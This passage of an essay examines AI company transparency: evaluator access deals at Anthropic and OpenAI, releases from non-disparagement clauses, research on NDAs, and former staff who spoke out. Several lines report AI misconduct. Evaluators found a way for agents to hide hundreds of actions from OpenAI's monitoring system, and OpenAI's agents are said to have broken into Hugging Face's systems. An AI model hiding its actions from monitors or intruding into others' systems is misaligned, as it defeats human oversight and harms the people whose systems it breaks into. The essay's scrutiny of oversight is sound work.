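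None of this justifies keeping everything secret. The 3 per cent figure for the safety team's share of chips might embarrass a company, but a competitor would learn little from it about building a model. The hard cases are facts both commercially valuable and relevant to safety, such as a design that makes a model more capable and its reasoning harder to read. A person familiar with past dealings between AI companies and evaluators said these overlaps led to disputes and redactions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

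### Permission to talk to evaluators

On 15 October 2026, two weeks after OpenAI announced its dismissals, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would get laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to those of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encouraged staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues working on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. It excluded customer data, legally privileged information and the internal designs of its models from the arrangement.

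Anthropic cannot veto METR's published findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. These terms apply only to METR for now. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that reviews part of Anthropic's risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI had tried a more restricted arrangement over the summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site, and the devices they used never left the building. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary.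 OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions.

Readers of the summary therefore could not tell how much OpenAI had removed. This matters even if every redaction was justified, because readers who know something is missing can ask about it. The pilot was still useful. The evaluators found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed all the flaws that affected its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked this.

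In November OpenAI began a larger programme with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. This is some evidence against the dismissed researchers' fear that OpenAI would use their case as an excuse to withdraw from outside assessment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside the company studying whether its models try to undermine human control. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which the summer's evaluators had been less free to do.

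Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme but argued that it fell short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Under the terms he quoted, Apollo can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can prove it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings. But if an employee describes something that left no written trace, the company can keep it out of the report by declining to confirm it.

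### Is permission worth more than freedom to criticise?

For a current employee with confidential evidence, clear permission to speak to a named outsider is probably more useful than freedom to criticise. If the researcher works at Anthropic and is free only to criticise, she can say that her safety team has too few chips, and the company can disagree. Under the METR arrangement, she could give METR the 3 per cent figure, since it falls under none of Anthropic's named exclusions. METR could compare it with internal records and publish a finding that Anthropic could not veto. The public would then have an independent assessment, and she would not have broken any promise of confidentiality.

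Permission to speak is more useful when it is precise. Balesni says that OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt, and Korbak says that talking to METR was his job, but that did not settle which information they could share or which apps they could use. Korbak now wants companies to write clear rules for how staff deal with auditors. Such rules would also help an honest company, which could point to the one an employee had broken. Useful rules would name the people an employee may speak to, the subjects she must avoid and the approved channels, and would protect her from losing her job over an honest mistake about the limits.

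Even a clear rule can stop staff from discussing the most important subject. The three dismissed researchers worried that new architectures might make models harder to understand, and Anthropic tells its staff not to discuss architectures with METR. An Anthropic employee with the same worry could describe how a model behaves or say that it has become harder to monitor, but perhaps not describe the design that caused this. The company could partly fix this by letting one or two evaluators examine such designs on its premises without taking notes away.

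A company that only lets staff speak to an evaluator also still controls who listens. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to avoid quarrels. Former employees may have no right to take part, and METR is unlikely to investigate a complaint about lobbying or military contracts. Someone like Sofia Liguori, who wanted to explain publicly why she objected to Google's military work, would gain far more from freedom to criticise than from permission to speak to an evaluator.

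The two freedoms are more useful together. If METR ignored the researcher's evidence, or Anthropic redacted it without good reason, she would be free to criticise the review publicly for missing something important, even if she still could not say what it was.

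## Do freed employees speak, and do outsiders learn from it?

In late May 2024, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms in their exit agreements. Within days, contributors to the forum LessWrong tried to find out who had been released. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that over 500 former employees might have signed such an agreement, but found only five who had publicly reported a release.

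### Five out of 500

The contributors compiled a list of former OpenAI staff and their current employers, using some data from a project called AI Watch, and acknowledged that it was incomplete. They could not see who had signed a non-disparagement agreement, but assumed that most people had, because refusing put vested equity at risk. They invited anyone not bound by one to say so in a comment or email, and updated the list as people replied.

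The 500 were therefore people who might have signed, and some had not. The post named at least nine former employees in government, policy and safety-testing jobs as examples. Three of them, including Geoffrey Irving, research director of the UK AI Safety Institute, replied that they had never signed. A fourth, Beth Barnes, who led research at the evaluator METR, reported that OpenAI had recently released her.

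The figure of five was also a poor guide to how many people OpenAI had freed. One reply came from someone who had worked there in 2017, before staff had equity to lose. OpenAI had emailed this person a release from only the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms. They were still bound to keep the agreement secret, so they couldn't announce the release until they had asked OpenAI's HR department for permission to mention the agreement, which it gave. Other released employees might have stayed silent instead of asking.

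OpenAI instead told people who had left more recently that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", which presumably covered the secrecy term too. So these people had a weaker promise about criticism but could more safely tell others about it.

Kelsey Piper, whose reporting had exposed the agreement, joined the discussion and said she was confident that OpenAI had released people widely. About half a dozen former employees she had interviewed before the reversal had since told her they were free, as had many others. Apart from people with mutual agreements, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email. Those who had signed earlier did not always receive one, but could get a release by asking. OpenAI would have had the most reason to leave bound those former employees who were willing to talk to a reporter, so their releases are good evidence that it kept its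 word.

The post's title refers to a trick that some internet companies use. A company publishes a statement that it has never received a secret government order for customer data. If it later receives one, it cannot say so, but it can delete the statement. The version for OpenAI's former staff was simpler. If Bob and Joe both say they are free of their non-disparagement agreements and Alice says nothing, people will start to wonder whether she is still bound. But this works only if most of those who are free say so, and few did. One former employee who had been released thought that most of the others didn't want to disparage OpenAI or be associated with a controversy, which could easily explain Alice's silence too.

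### Former staff who now judge AI companies

The LessWrong contributors worried most about people whose new jobs involved judging OpenAI, such as Paul Christiano, head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and Jade Leung, chief technology officer of its British counterpart. They did not establish that either had signed a non-disparagement agreement. They argued that the public could hardly trust someone to evaluate or regulate a company they had promised never to criticise, and asked anyone in such a job who was free to criticise OpenAI to say so.

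One participant in the discussion doubted that the agreements mattered much in these jobs. The participant argued that officials and evaluators already avoid attacking companies in public because they want to appear impartial, and that several of these posts require people to give up their equity anyway. Another replied that an official who normally keeps quiet may one day feel obliged to speak, and should not then have an undisclosed reason to hold back. The first participant agreed and admitted overstating the objection.

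They also disagreed about the contract's promise not to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with its suppliers, investors and others. The original post interpreted this as a ban on anything that might make the company less valuable, which could include writing a costly regulation. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee, thought it only stopped people from stealing business relationships. If he was right, an official could write the regulation but might still breach the separate ban on criticism by publicly explaining that OpenAI's conduct had made it necessary.

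On either interpretation, the secrecy term made things worse because it barred the official from mentioning the promise. Public bodies can manage a conflict of interest, for example by giving a decision to somebody else, but only if they know about it.

### Does lifting the ban bring out more criticism?

Barnes doubted that the non-disparagement clause was the main reason people stayed quiet. She had signed the exit agreement but wrote that the risk of a penalty had never affected her decisions, because she assumed the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. She cared more about being known as someone who keeps agreements, so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information.

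She had still felt unable to share honest criticism beyond a small circle, and thought many other researchers felt the same. She said the main reasons were confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power, and researchers' wish to be neutral experts instead of campaigners. She wrote that a company might become less keen to collaborate with a critic, or might make life harder for the critic's friends who still worked there. Releasing people from a non-disparagement clause removes none of these pressures. This is only one person's account, and an anonymous survey of staff at several AI companies would show how common her experience is.

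Evidence from other industries suggests that legal restrictions matter more than Barnes thought. *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026), published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, found that reviews on the employer-rating site Glassdoor became more negative after California, New Jersey and Illinois stopped employers from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct.

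The three states passed other measures against harassment at about the same time, which should have improved workplaces and raised ratings. Sockin and colleagues therefore compared industries within each state as well as comparing states. In their 2022 working paper, which used about 3.7 million reviews, they estimated that ratings fell by 0.27 stars in an industry where everyone had signed an NDA, relative to one where nobody had. About 60 per cent of workers in the average industry had signed, so the average fall was 0.27 × 0.6 = 0.16 stars, or 4.7 per cent of the mean rating of 3.48. The final version gives a fall of about 6 per cent.

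Among reviewers who gave three stars or fewer, the laws also reduced the share who hid their job title by 23 per cent. Job seekers can learn more from a complaint if they know the reviewer's job. Workers also filed 26 per cent more sexual harassment charges with the federal employment regulator, though that estimate comes from a simpler comparison between states.

Publicity about NDAs accounted for 20 to 30 per cent of the effects on ratings and job titles. Former staff cannot act on a release they don't know about, so a company should write to everyone it releases, including those who left long ago.

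Employees also talked more to journalists. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) compared press coverage of companies based in the three states with coverage of companies elsewhere, from 2018 to 2021. After the laws, journalists wrote more about companies in the three states, and more of the articles cited employees or anonymous sources. Negative articles increased, with no clear change in positive ones. Investors also reacted more strongly to negative articles than before, which suggests that the articles contained real news. Financial coverage did not change, as one would expect if the laws left trade secrets protected.

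The increase came from companies that had many employees or already attracted a lot of press attention. Holstead and colleagues suggest that companies with many employees find it harder to identify a source. Frontier AI companies attract press attention, but their safety teams are small.

Neither study shows what would happen if a company lifted only a ban on criticism. Both studies counted non-disparagement clauses and confidentiality agreements together as NDAs, and the laws they examined weakened both kinds of agreement, so the effects would be larger than those of a release that leaves confidentiality in place. But the laws freed people to discuss only unlawful conduct. OpenAI let most former staff criticise it on any subject, so its release could have had a larger effect in that respect.

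### What former AI staff have revealed

Former AI employees who speak publicly have mostly given opinions and few facts that outsiders didn't already know. For example, Todor Markov's declaration in support of the 2025 brief by former OpenAI employees was mostly his interpretation of documents that Vox had already published.

OpenAI's release probably helped the twelve people behind the brief to come forward. Markov's accusation that Altman had lied would clearly have breached the old non-disparagement clause, so anyone who had signed it would have risked their equity. But twelve people is only about 2 per cent of the 500 on the LessWrong list.

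Jacob Coxon reached a much larger audience. He had spent three years pretraining AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that his post had over 150 million views by 10 September.

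Much of this was familiar. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that others had given the same warning before. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI at 5 per cent.

Coxon's new information was about what people inside the companies say in private. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear privately. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he told WIRED colleagues had described the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity". This helps outsiders judge whether companies believe their own warnings, but they can't check a private conversation unless someone else who took part describes it.

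He did not accuse Anthropic of a particular failure. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but worried that racing would push it to cut corners. Forlini complained that he had not answered the most important question, what people should do about the danger.

Coxon probably did not need a release from Anthropic, because when he joined in May 2026 its policy already ruled out non-disparagement clauses that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI's reforms may have mattered more to him. He still held OpenAI equity when he criticised the company, and under its exit terms of early 2024 he could have lost that equity. If he left on OpenAI's later standard terms, which had no non-disparagement clause, he could criticise the company without that risk.

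### What followed Coxon's resignation

The Anthropic researchers' safety warnings drew a wider reaction in Congress than earlier warnings from AI company staff, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). Democrats led the calls for new rules, but some Republicans joined them, including Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee that oversees the Commerce Department. Another Republican, Representative Anna Paulina Luna, asked for a special House session on AI. Within two days, another safety researcher at Anthropic and one at Google had announced that they were resigning too, according to Mint's *‘They want to slow down’*.

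Coxon drew much of the attention but was less responsible for the legislation. In July, six members of the House had already proposed independent security audits of powerful models, and the Senate's majority leader, John Thune, said he had been working on a bill "for quite a while". California's governor signed a law on AI auditors the day after Coxon's post, too soon for the post to have caused it. People were also already alarmed because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems that summer.

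Attention can still change how companies behave. Wiblin argues that public objections from staff have achieved a lot with modest effort, partly because companies fear that employees will decide they are working for the bad guys and leave. A warning from a respected colleague could therefore be effective even if it contains no new facts.

Wiblin also describes how the leak of a draft federal AI bill, which Anthropic had been circulating privately, led to a more specific result. Critics objected that only one federal official, acting through one court, could have halted dangerous work at an AI company, and that the draft would override many state AI laws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about state laws. The critics could ask Anthropic to change a particular clause, whereas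 Coxon had given the company nothing so definite to correct.

### Speech that companies welcome

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and two months before Coxon resigned, more than 1,300 current employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked for tools that would make it possible to deliberately slow the automated development of AI. Nolan reports that the signers included senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

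The letter gave outsiders evidence that the worry is common among people who have chosen to stay, which a single resignation cannot do. It is weaker evidence of whether companies tolerate criticism, because many of their leaders agreed with its aim. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in early September that he favoured voluntary steps to slow down, as well as binding rules for every company. An employee risks little by signing a letter that her managers agree with, but much more by saying that her own company has broken a promise.

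It was also easier to agree than to act. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training while they investigated what their models had done, and Nolan attributes this partly to the growing concern. But OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August, about a week before Pachocki's post, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. That autumn, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, reported by KJZZ, she and her colleagues said that she had coined the term "pacing" in this sense.

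| Who spoke | What outsiders learned | Did a release help? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former OpenAI staff who replied on LessWrong, 2024 | New facts about the wording of OpenAI's emails | Yes, for those who had signed | Corrections to the list |
| Twelve former OpenAI staff, 2025 | Mostly opinion and an interpretation of published documents | Probably, for any who had signed | The judge refused the brief |
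| Jacob Coxon, 2026 | Opinion, and an account of what colleagues say in private | Probably not at Anthropic; OpenAI's new exit terms may have | Wide attention in Congress and elsewhere |
| Over 1,300 current staff, 2026 | How widely staff shared a concern | No sign that they needed one | Some support from company leaders |

Daniel Kokotajlo's account and the documents Vox published revealed the most about OpenAI's contracts, and both came out before OpenAI wrote to its former staff.

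### How far to trust people who leave

People who resign and then criticise a company are not a fair sample of its staff. Those who thought it was doing well are more likely to have stayed, and those who left satisfied have less reason to write about it. In a company with thousands of employees, a few will think it reckless no matter how careful it is.

Former employees may also be angry with their old managers, though Coxon gives little sign of this. He told the television programme Meet the Press that the people running the AI companies were "completely genuine" in wanting to slow down, and he suggested letting them regulate themselves while Congress worked out longer-term rules. He also resigned two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. Giving up that money makes it more likely that he meant what he wrote, though he could still be wrong.

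Other critics have interests readers should know about. Markov worked for a competitor, though he also stood to lose money if Musk won. Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, which is likely to have more influence if people take warnings about AI seriously. These interests don't make their claims false, but they are reasons to look for other evidence.

Employees also see only part of a company. Coxon, who spent about four months at Anthropic, could describe how his colleagues talked and how the competition felt, but he was less able to judge the work of safety teams he had not belonged to. Others who resign say too little to check. NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* called the letter that Mrinank Sharma published on leaving Anthropic "cryptic".

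A good reply to these objections is that outsiders can compare several accounts. In the earlier example, criticism from former staff raised an observer's estimate that a company had a serious hidden problem from 30 per cent to about 77. If that criticism came from one person, a second, equally reliable critic who had learned of the problem independently would raise the estimate to about 96 per cent. If the second critic were only repeating the first, the estimate should stay at about 77.

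Whether two warnings are independent depends partly on whether the people giving them have talked to each other. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that Coxon met Kokotajlo before resigning, and that Kokotajlo told him leaving was the right decision. The two worked on different problems and may still know different things, but the same general warning from both should not count as two separate discoveries.

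The best support for Coxon came from people who still worked at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was right about what staff believed. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, who leads another team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Both men risked embarrassing a company they had not left, so a grudge is unlikely to explain their statements.

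They did not support everything Coxon wrote. Hubinger said he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", although it did not yet have a plan for aligning AI systems much more capable than people. So outsiders have good evidence that senior staff at Anthropic fear a catastrophe, but much weaker evidence for Coxon's charge that the company is acting irresponsibly. The fear also does not show how large the danger is. Hubinger's figure was close to the typical answer machine learning researchers gave in 2022, long before today's models existed, when asked about humanity losing control of advanced AI.

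Public hearings let people compare such accounts more directly. On 5 October 2026, Coxon, Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified to the New York City Council, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta appeared at the same hearing, so council members could ask a company about a claim its former employee had just made. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send someone only after the council speaker's office warned that it could subpoena them. The council is also considering a proposal to give whistleblowers a share of the penalties that AI companies pay.
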